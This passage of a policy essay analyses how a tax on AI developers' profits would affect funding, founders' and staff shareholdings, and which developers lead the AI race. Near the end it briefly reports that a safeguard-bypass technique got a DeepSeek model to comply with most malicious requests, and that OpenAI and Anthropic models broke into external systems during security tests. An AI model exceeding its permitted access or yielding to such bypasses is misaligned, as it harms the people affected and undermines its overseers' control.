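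Google's position is similar, since Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. But strategic investors also care about the value of their shares. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from raising the value of their stakes in Anthropic. A tax would weaken the strategic motive only if it covered cloud and chip profits as well as developers' profits.

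Developers can also get around the limit by borrowing. Lenders are paid before shareholders and need only interest, so a profit tax hardly affects them while the company survives. But they are poorly suited to financing a gamble, because a lender who thought the developer had a 20% chance of repaying would need a promise of five times the loan just to break even on average. Developers can borrow more cheaply against assets that keep their value if they lose the race, such as data centres. They can also rent data centres that other companies build. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments includes leases.

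Sales matter more than they did in 2018, when OpenAI had no products. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in as much revenue in less than five quarters as it raised in its record share sale. Running costs consume much of that revenue, but the company can spend whatever is left on research without any investor's approval.

A profit tax takes little of this money while a developer spends as fast as it earns. Anthropic had an operating loss on $17 billion of revenue in its third quarter, so an added tax on that quarter alone would probably have raised nothing. As sales grow, a developer can postpone the tax by spending more on its next model, which its leaders may want to do anyway. If the state paid its share of such costs immediately, the $60 billion that investors provide in the illustration would pay for $100 billion of spending. The tax would then reduce the supply of private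 money without reducing the developer's budget.

Investors may also expect Congress to repeal the tax before it costs them much. If they put the chance of repeal at 50%, the 40% tax in the illustration becomes an expected tax of 20%, and the developer can raise $80 billion. They have some reason to expect repeal, since Congress ended each of the excess-profits taxes it enacted during the two world wars and the Korean War within about five years. Many investors in AI expect their largest profits later than that.

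Investors' expectations can also reduce funding before a tax exists. Landymore reports that fear of tighter regulation has lowered AI companies' share prices after Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. Worries about the industry's spending also contributed, so the effect of politics alone is unclear. But a tax that investors expected to be permanent could make fundraising harder years before a developer owed any of it.

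### Whether money limits the pace

A developer needs chips and researchers as well as money, and if either is scarcer than money, losing some funding may not slow it down. The table shows how outsiders could tell which of the three limits a developer's pace.

| What limits the pace | If the developer suddenly has more money | If it suddenly has less |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It buys more computing and trains its next model sooner | It cancels orders or delays training |
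| Chips and data centres | It pays higher prices or leaves the money in the bank | It spends its savings and keeps to its schedule |
| Researchers | It makes larger job offers, with little effect on its computing | It loses staff to richer rivals |

Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 fits the second row best. It held more than $100 billion and paid $5 billion for computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company short of money would have avoided these contracts. Anthropic may have ordered too little computing in advance, but either way, more money from investors would not have helped much that quarter. Brockman's diary shows that OpenAI was in a similar position in late 2017, although within months its leaders thought they could compete only with far more money.

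OpenAI's current fundraising offers a better test. If OpenAI cuts its computing orders or delays its next large model in 2027, while Google DeepMind, which can draw on Google's advertising profits, keeps to its plans, that would suggest that a lack of money was holding OpenAI back. The comparison would be clearest if OpenAI's sales held up, because weak sales would give it less reason to expand as well as less money. If OpenAI keeps training on schedule after investors turn it down, a tax that works through investors will probably do little to slow it.

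A shortage of chips would also delay the effect of a tax on the industry as a whole. Suppose chipmakers can produce only a fixed number of chips next year and a tax reduces every developer's budget by 40%. Chip prices would fall until developers had bought nearly all of the chips, so developers would train almost as much as before. Over several years, lower prices would lead chipmakers to build fewer factories, and the tax would begin to slow the race.

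## Shares held by founders and staff

Founders and employees are shareholders too, though most received their shares for their work instead of buying them. By lowering the value of their shares, a profit tax could affect both the people who set a developer's pace and those who do its research.

### How shares turn into money

A new employee usually receives a grant of shares that vests, or is earned in stages, over about four years. Someone who leaves after a year typically keeps a quarter. Some grants are options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and their value rises and falls by a larger percentage than the share price. For example, an option to buy at $10 is worth about $40 when the share is worth $50. If the share falls 20%, to $40, the option falls 25%, to $30.

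Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Employees may owe tax on them before they can sell any, as Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity*. A tender offer gives them a chance to sell. The company decides who may sell and how much, and it usually takes the price from its latest fundraising.

The price of a company's shares depends partly on how its models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz connects with a period when its models had lost ground in practical use. Prediction markets implied that the company was worth about 4% less after the news, and he thinks their earlier estimates already reflected some of the slowdown. An employee who helps the next model regain the lead therefore also helps raise the price of everyone's shares.

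### Tender offers in 2025 and 2026

Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026, according to figures from The Information cited by Wilson. By then OpenAI had held at least eight sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. The table shows the main sales since the start of 2025.

| Sale | Valuation | Who could sell | Buyer | Amount sold |
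|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $58 billion | Staff with two years' service, up to $2 million each | Anthropic | Not published |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years | Outside investors | $6.6 billion |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | Current and former staff with a year's service | Outside investors | Less than the $6 billion investors had lined up |
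| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | Current and former staff | OpenAI | About $7 billion |

Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026) gives the terms of Anthropic's second sale and the size of OpenAI's 2025 sale. OpenAI staff sold about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion in shares that the company allowed them to sell in 2025.

Employees who keep their shares may still care about money. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (2026) attributes the shortfall to optimism among staff who expected the company to go public soon. Investors in Anthropic's February funding round, which used the same valuation as the tender offer, paid $259.14 a share according to Forge Global, or $25.91 after adjusting for a later ten-for-one split. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. An employee who kept $1 million of shares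 in the spring therefore had $3.2 million at the November price.

OpenAI itself bought the shares in the August 2026 sale for $7 billion, Rahmoune (2026) reports in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*. That money, about half of OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss, could have bought a great deal of computing power. OpenAI presumably thought it would lose people if they could not turn their shares into cash, so the personal wealth of staff is a cost of racing as well as a reason for it.

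### What the founders own

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates from the company's filing that each co-founder held about 240 million shares in September 2026, or about 1.4% of the company. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the public offering for $280 million. The day after trading began, each founder's remaining stake was worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*.

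The founders gave up no control in the sale, because their majority of the votes comes from the separate Class F share. Each received more cash than most families could spend in several lifetimes, and a later fall in the share price can't reduce it. But they kept nearly 99% of their shares, so they still have a very large financial interest in what Anthropic does next.

The rest of the staff also hold valuable shares. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, an average of nearly $44 million. If that total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, who joined when the shares were already expensive.

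Brockman holds the largest known personal stake in OpenAI. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he disclosed that it was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company, and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). Musk's lawyers presented this alongside a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

Brockman answered that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He added that when he received the stake in 2018, nothing suggested that OpenAI would succeed financially. This second claim is hard to accept fully, because the diary shows him thinking about how to become a billionaire a year earlier. In September 2017, he and Sutskever had also admitted to Musk that the prospect of a financial return was driving their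 decisions.

Still, money can matter even when it is secondary, and a question in a diary does not show how Brockman would have chosen between $1 billion and the mission. The figure is more useful for judging what a tax would do. His stake is now worth thirty times his target, and he has kept working. A tax that halved the stake would leave him with fifteen times the target, so a wish for $1 billion cannot explain why he would race today.

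Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He later mentioned a tiny indirect interest through an old Y Combinator fund. He also owns shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as Reddit, and running OpenAI has made it easier for him to raise money for other ventures. But he gains far less than Brockman when OpenAI's value rises, and nobody has suggested that he is less eager to win. A tax that works by lowering the value of OpenAI's shares would barely affect him.

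### The staff revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 without giving staff a clear reason. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his removal.

When the board acted, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times what OpenAI had been worth early that year. If the company fell apart, the sale would not happen, the shares would become nearly worthless, and many employees would lose millions of dollars.

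The signers of the letter instead appealed to the mission, writing that the board had "undermined our mission and company." They may well have believed this, because the board had not told them what Altman had done wrong. But the board's duty was to humanity, not to investors or staff, and OpenAI had deliberately given it the power to overrule commercial interests. Someone who cared only about the mission would have had reason to hear the directors out before threatening to take the whole research team to Microsoft.

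Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised to match the pay of anyone who came, and nobody would have to leave if the threat succeeded. Business Insider later reported that most staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Colleagues could easily have noticed whose name was missing from a list of 700.

Money alone does not explain why nearly all the staff signed. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so around half of the staff had joined within the year and would have had few vested shares to sell, if any. They signed too, though they still had future shares to protect. Sutskever signed after voting to remove Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. He had risked billions of dollars of his own by voting that way, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind because of the share sale.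 Fear that OpenAI would collapse is a better explanation.

Most plausibly, loyalty and fear for the company produced the revolt, and the shares made it nearly unanimous by removing any reason to stay out of it. This matters for any attempt to slow down from within, because a board that orders a pause has to keep its researchers, who may own shares that the pause would make less valuable. Anthropic's filing also gives employees a formal role by creating Class E shares, which let staff other than the founders vote on certain limited matters.

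If a tax had lowered OpenAI's valuation by a fifth in 2023, the staff would have had a fifth less money at stake. That probably would not have led many of them to side with the board.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or disclose that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which most people would assume they already owned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, leaving them no practical way to sell their shares.

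Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises.

The power could keep staff quiet even if OpenAI never used it. An employee with $2 million in shares would have refused to sign only if speaking freely was worth more than $2 million to them. Kokotajlo refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, but his case is famous because it was so unusual. Some of those who signed may have had no criticism to make, and others may have agreed to stay quiet to keep their shares.

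The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content with its pace. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released them from their agreements, former employees joined the open letter asking for a right to warn the public. The publicity may have encouraged them as much as the release did, but the timing suggests that some critics had kept quiet to protect their shares. A tax that lowered the value of those shares would slightly reduce what critics could lose by speaking out. Banning such agreements would do much more, and would not require a tax.

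### What the tax would do to a holding

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn for them after tax, so they pay less for it if they expect a lasting tax on its profits. Suppose AI profits make up half of a company's value and an added tax takes 40% of them. The company loses 20% of its value, and an employee's $10 million holding falls to $8 million.

The loss depends on how much of the company's value comes from AI. The same holding would fall to $6 million at a developer that gets all its value from AI, but only to $9.6 million at a large group that gets a tenth of its value from AI.

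Employees would still be better off if their developer led. Suppose the $10 million holding would be worth $4 million if the company fell behind. The table shows the gain from leading under no tax, a tax that takes a fifth of the company's value in either case, and an excess-profits tax that takes half of any value above the $4 million level.

| Tax | Holding if the company leads | Holding if it falls behind | Gain from leading |
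|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| A fifth of the value in either case | $8 million | $3.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Half of the value above $4 million | $7 million | $4 million | $3 million |

The first tax weakens the financial incentive by a fifth and the excess-profits tax weakens it by half. The figure for the first tax may be too high, because to many people, going from $4 million to $8 million matters about as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. Someone who thinks in proportions and has little other wealth would find leading just as attractive after the first tax, because it would still multiply their holding by 2.5. The excess-profits tax would reduce that multiple to 1.75.

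For most employees, the incentive is weak even without a tax. If one engineer's extra effort raises the company's chance of leading by a hundredth of a percentage point, it adds $600 to the expected value of that engineer's own shares, or $480 after the first tax. Both amounts are too small to make the engineer work much harder. For a founder who holds 2,000 times as much and can change the whole company's plans, a decision that raises the chance of leading by one percentage point is worth $120 million without the tax and $96 million with it. A founder willing to take a safety risk for $120 million would probably take it for $96 million.

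The tax would also affect new employees less than existing ones. Companies generally set a recruit's grant in dollars and then work out the number of shares. If the price falls by 20%, the recruit gets 25% more shares and other shareholders bear the cost. An employee who joined three years ago gets no extra shares to make up for the fall.

A loss of wealth gives some of those older employees a reason to keep working. A researcher who plans to retire with $9 million would have to stay on if the tax cut the value of their shares from $10 million to $8 million, which would keep an experienced person in the race for longer.

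Ordinary price movements can be as large as the fall a profit tax might cause. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 four sessions later, a fall of 27%, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each founder lost about $7 billion on paper, and Anthropic gave no sign of changing its plans. Four sessions are too few to show much, and shareholders could hope for a recovery, which a permanent tax would not allow. But people who accept swings of this size as part of the job may not react strongly to a one-time fall of 20%.

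A tax could matter more if it came before staff could sell their shares. Novaknown reports that employees could sell 10% of their restricted shares from the first trade and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The founders must wait about 180 days before selling 29% of theirs. Employees who expected Congress to pass a tax would want to sell before investors also came to expect it, and those with enough cash might then leave the company.

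### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, though they can change their minds. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. By late November, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put it at $112 billion.

Some of the giving is harder to undo. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his listed total, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors no longer own what they put in. The shares are worth about $380 million at the offer price, and Lichtenberg reports that Amodei still votes them. Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' donations at up to three to one.

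A sincere pledge to charity makes a founder less greedy, but the share price still matters to him just as much. Each 1% rise in the price adds about $1.1 billion to the amount the seven founders have promised to charity. A founder who thinks the money will save lives could feel obliged to seek a higher price, and would find this easier to justify to himself and his colleagues than someone who wanted the money for luxuries.

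If a profit tax lowers the share price by 20%, a founder who has $20 billion in shares and intends to keep the pledge loses $0.8 billion personally, and the founder's causes lose $3.2 billion. Whether this discourages racing depends partly on how the government spends the revenue. If the founder considered that spending half as valuable per dollar as the causes, the causes' loss would count as $1.6 billion in the founder's eyes. A donor who considered it equally valuable would not mind that part of the tax, so it would not reduce the donor's reason to race.

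The pledge is limited evidence of what the founders want. Giving away 80% of $20 billion leaves $4 billion, so they wouldn't have to change how they live. The pledge is also revocable, and making it before a public offering helps the company's reputation. The amount the founders have transferred to charities a few years after they become free to sell their shares will be better evidence.

### Capital gains tax

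The United States already taxes the profit people make when they sell shares. The top federal rate on shares held for more than a year is 23.8%, including a 3.8% tax on investment income, and California charges up to another 13.3%. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares and sold them for $280 million would owe up to about $67 million in federal tax.

The same founder owes no capital gains tax on the $20 billion of unsold shares, however much they have risen. Under current law, heirs who inherit the shares do not owe tax on the rise during the founder's lifetime, and a founder who gives them to charity also avoids the tax. A profit tax lowers the value of every share, whether or not anyone sells it. If it cut the price by 20%, the founder's unsold shares would lose $4 billion in value, including losses on the part meant for charity. Capital gains tax on the $4 billion of shares not meant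 for charity would come to less than $1 billion, and would be due only after a sale.

Capital gains tax affects employees less than it affects founders. When a company pays an employee in shares, the employee owes ordinary income tax on the shares' value on the day they are delivered, and only later growth counts as a capital gain. A higher capital gains rate would therefore mostly affect founders and early staff, who have the largest gains. Founders also have the most say over the pace of development.

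Capital gains tax is better suited to slowing a race than a profit tax with generous deductions in one respect. Raising it does not make training cheaper for the developer, because the developer cannot deduct training costs from its shareholders' tax bills. But an ordinary capital gains tax applies to shares in every kind of company, so it gives a founder no reason to choose safer work over frontier AI. Pension funds, charities and most foreign investors also generally owe no American tax on such gains. And the tax encourages people to hold their shares for longer, which would keep their wealth dependent on the developer's place in the race.

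## Whether a tax would shift the lead to developers who care less about profit

A profit tax would not slow every developer by the same amount, so it could change who leads the race as well as how fast the race goes. Someone who fears this might argue as follows:

1. Some developers care much less about profit than others.
2. A profit tax slows the developers who care most about profit.
3. The developers who care least about it therefore gain ground.
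4. Those developers are more dangerous.

Under this selection argument, a tax can make the outcome worse even if no developer becomes more reckless, because it leaves more of the race to developers who were already reckless.

In a hypothetical example, profit-led developers do 60 units of frontier work a year and all other developers do 40. A tax cuts the profit-led developers' work by 30%, to 42 units, and the others' work by 5%, to 38. Total work falls by 20%, which slows the race, but the others' share rises from 40% to 47.5%.

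Even the developers who care less about profit do less frontier work under the tax than before. If each unit of that work carries some danger, the tax makes the world safer whoever does the work. The argument against shifting the lead to these developers holds only if the danger depends on who wins the race.

### Developers that might keep going

Caring little about profit is different from needing little of it. A founder may be indifferent to money but depend on investors who want a return, or may want money but have enough income from another business to keep developing AI without profiting from it. The table shows four developers that people might expect to continue under a tax.

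| Developer | Money | Control | Latest models | Need for investors | Reach of a US profit tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | $51.3 billion in cash, plus sales | Musk | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Moderate | Within reach |
| Meta | Advertising profits | Zuckerberg | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Low | Within reach |
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion raised, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | Sutskever is chief executive | None released by August 2026 | Total | Within reach, but it has no profits |
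| DeepSeek | About $23 billion raised in 2026 | Liang, with all the votes | Open models | High | Outside, apart from any US profits |

None of the four leads the field. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the Grok and Muse Spark releases alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out the same month. These releases show that xAI and Meta are still competing, but not that their models are as good as OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot judge how Safe Superintelligence compares because they have not seen a model from it.

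AI revenue at Musk's SpaceX nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking revenue from its Starlink satellite internet service, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX's cash doubled in nine months to $51.3 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

SpaceX has 8.2 billion publicly traded Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares that don't trade. If each Class B share carries ten votes, a common ratio at founder-led companies, that class would have about 87% of the votes, and other shareholders could do little except sell. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) links the 8% fall to $18 billion of capital spending in one quarter. At that rate, the company's cash would last less than nine months without other income, though not all of the spending is for AI.

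Musk's company also seems to care more about money than the selection argument assumes. Gerut writes that part of its AI revenue comes from leasing out computing power and from reported deals with Anthropic and Google. A developer that wanted only to win would hesitate to do business with two of its main rivals. The income may pay for xAI's own models, but a company that makes such deals would probably respond to a tax on them.

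Meta can wait longer for a profit. It reported operating losses of more than $70 billion in its virtual-reality division from 2021 to 2025. Advertising income covered the losses, and Zuckerberg's voting control kept other shareholders from ending them. He presumably expected virtual reality to make money eventually, so the losses are evidence of patience and control rather than indifference to profit. A tax on AI profits would leave Meta most of its advertising income, unless officials attributed much of that income to AI.

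Safe Superintelligence has no revenue and doesn't plan to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). A profit tax would therefore collect nothing from it today. It may care less about sales than any other developer, but it depends on investors at least as much as any of them. It had raised $7 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026, and its investors can get their money back only if it makes a profit later or they sell to someone who expects one.

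Like the cloud companies that back Anthropic, Nvidia can gain from sales that a tax on developers' profits would not cover. Safe Superintelligence had mainly used Google's chips and will now get a large supply of Nvidia's, according to 余 (2026) in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek fits the selection argument best. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded, funded all of DeepSeek's work until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). That June, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first round open to outsiders, including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself.

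Liang told investors beforehand that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and nothing else, according to a source in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). People raising money usually promise a return, so this is better evidence of his motives than a mission statement. Still, investors who admired DeepSeek's research may have liked hearing it.

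The terms heavily favoured Liang, who has 100% of the votes. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that every outside investor except a national AI fund had to give up its votes, put its money into an entity that Liang holds, and agree not to sell for five years.

Investors still wanted more, and in October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) after increasing its target twice (Gonzalez, 2026, *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the new investors' stake at 17.3% and the company's value at about 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek therefore needs money from investors but can make decisions without their approval.

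The company's sales could not have funded such fast growth. In the first seven months of 2026, it took in about 475 million yuan, lost more than 700 million and spent 11 billion on AI infrastructure, according to 钛媒体. But its sales have been growing quickly, and it is preparing to list its shares. Liang may find it harder to ignore profit once they trade publicly.

State investors supplied 27% of the October round, compared with 2% of the June round, according to figures from The Information relayed in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). A government that wants Chinese AI to succeed might keep investing even if it expected a loss. But these investors include two phone companies and a life insurer, which have their own reasons to want a return.

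An American tax would not reach profits earned in China, so part of the shift in the lead would be from American to Chinese developers, whatever their motives.

The price of chips would limit DeepSeek's gains. 钛媒体 reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs DeepSeek about 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent the entire October round on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, compared with about 220,000 at a fifth of the price. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that spending on computing could rise several times over as models grow.

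### Who slows down more

The earlier model of a race between two developers can show how a tax would change each one's chance of winning. Suppose both value winning at 100, but profit makes up all of that value for the first developer and only 40 of it for the second. As before, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the numbers are invented.

| Tax | Profit-only developer spends | Mixed-motive developer spends | Total | Mixed-motive developer's share |
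|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 50%, nothing deductible | 11.8 | 18.9 | 30.8 | 62% |
| 50%, everything deductible | 23.7 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 62% |

After a 50% tax, winning is worth 50 to the profit-only developer and 80 to the mixed-motive developer. Deductions cut the cost of spending by the same proportion for both, so they change the pace of the race but not each developer's share of it. Only a lower tax rate reduces the shift. At 25%, the mixed-motive developer's share would be 55%.

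A government that refused deductions to slow the race would therefore still shift the lead to the developer that cares less about profit. In the model, a charge on computing power would avoid this because it would raise both developers' costs by the same proportion and leave their shares equal.

The model assumes that both developers can afford whatever they want to do, but in practice the one with the stronger mission may have less money. Meta and Google DeepMind can draw on profits from other businesses, while OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have to persuade investors. A tax that frightened investors could slow OpenAI more than Meta, even if Altman cares less about profit than Zuckerberg does. The lead would then move towards the companies with the most income from elsewhere, which is not what the selection argument predicts.

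It is also unclear which developers care less about profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, and both have strong non-financial motives. If those motives kept them racing despite the tax, it might mostly slow Google DeepMind, whose parent is an ordinary listed company, and leave OpenAI and Anthropic further ahead.

### Whether anyone would overtake the leaders

A group of developers can gain share without any of them taking the lead, because a tax does little for a developer that is far behind. Suppose the 60 units of profit-led work in the first illustration come from two developers doing 30 each. The tax cuts each of them to 21. A rival that loses just 5% would overtake them only if it had been doing more than 22 units before the tax, which is within about a quarter of the leaders' 30.

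Followers may also slow down when the leaders do. A developer that catches up by training its model on a leader's outputs has less to copy if the leaders advance more slowly. It would get closer to them without speeding up itself.

One reply to the selection argument is that frontier AI now costs too much for any private fortune, so every developer has to satisfy someone who wants a return. DeepSeek's history supports this. Liang refused outside money for more than two years before he accepted it. His 20 billion yuan would have paid for about a year of AI infrastructure at DeepSeek's rate of spending in early 2026, but only about two weeks at the rate of SpaceX's $18 billion quarter.

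Safe Superintelligence is short of money by the same standard. Its total funding, including the reported $5 billion from Nvidia, is less than OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in a single quarter. Sutskever thinks simply making today's language models larger brings diminishing returns, and a new method might need less computing power. But Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the company plans to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

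Musk might be an exception. In May 2026 Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that taking SpaceX public could make him the world's first trillionaire. With $1 trillion, he could pay $18 billion a quarter for almost 14 years. But he holds most of his fortune in shares, and to raise $72 billion a year after capital gains tax, he might have to sell about $94 billion of them. Selling that much would push the price down. Borrowing against the shares would postpone the tax, but lenders would want more collateral if the price fell. His fortune also depends partly on the AI profits that the new tax would reduce.

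These figures show that neither Liang nor Sutskever could fund a frontier developer alone, and they leave some doubt about whether Musk could. They don't settle whether Zuckerberg could, because his voting control also lets him spend Meta's income. Fortune has described his AI bet as worth more than $100 billion.

### Whether indifference to profit is dangerous

A company that doesn't need sales can wait to release a model until it is safe. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion and still had no product in August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might be about to release one. Most companies that had raised that much would have tried to sell something sooner. Keeping a model private prevents the public from misusing it, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Nvidia saw the company's confidential research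 before investing, but as a supplier and investor rather than a safety inspector.

The best-documented acts of restraint at the frontier also come from companies that say they have a mission. For example, Anthropic chose to hold back its first Claude model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported delays in 2026.

If a developer takes too much risk, shareholders who want their money back can sell, insurers can decline to cover its product, and customers can go elsewhere. A founder who believes he is saving the world and holds most of the votes can ignore more of these warnings. If he fears a worse rival, he could even decide that taking the risk is his duty.

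xAI's conduct in July 2025 gives this view some support. Its Grok chatbot praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, and the company launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. It did not publish a safety report on that model until August. A developer that was more worried about its customers might have waited. But within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, so at least one large customer was not deterred.

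Investors have not been strict about safety either, and commercial pressure seems to limit heavy spending better than it limits danger. SpaceX's shares fell because it was spending so much, while buyers eagerly bought Anthropic's shares after it warned them about human extinction.

DeepSeek's record is more worrying. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The agency may be biased, since it belongs to a rival country's government, but the difference is large. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. Axios points out that this can put dangerous tools beyond any company's ability to monitor or recall. A company that made its money by selling access to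 its models would have a commercial reason to keep control of them.

That does not show that indifference to profit is the cause. Openness also helps outside researchers find faults, and companies that want profit have released open models too. The leading American developers have also had serious failures. According to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models broke into external systems during security tests.

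The leading developer's location may matter more than its motive. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models, as Hiscott and colleagues report. It could ask the same of Musk or Zuckerberg, but it has no such authority over Liang. Altman has suggested that the leading companies are discussing collective action on safety, according to Umoh. If a tax moved the lead to a developer outside those talks, an agreement would be less useful, regardless of how much that developer cared about profit.

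Even if developers who care less about profit are more dangerous, a slower race could offset the risk added by the shift towards them. Suppose, again for illustration, that AGI from a profit-led developer has a 10% risk of causing a disaster, AGI from any other developer has a 20% risk, and each group's chance of being first equals its share of the work. In the first illustration, the share of developers who care less about profit rises from 40% to 47.5%, which raises the total risk from 14% to 14.75%. The additional time would have to reduce both groups' risks by about a twentieth to offset this. If the developers who care less about profit are the safer ones, the shift also reduces the risk.
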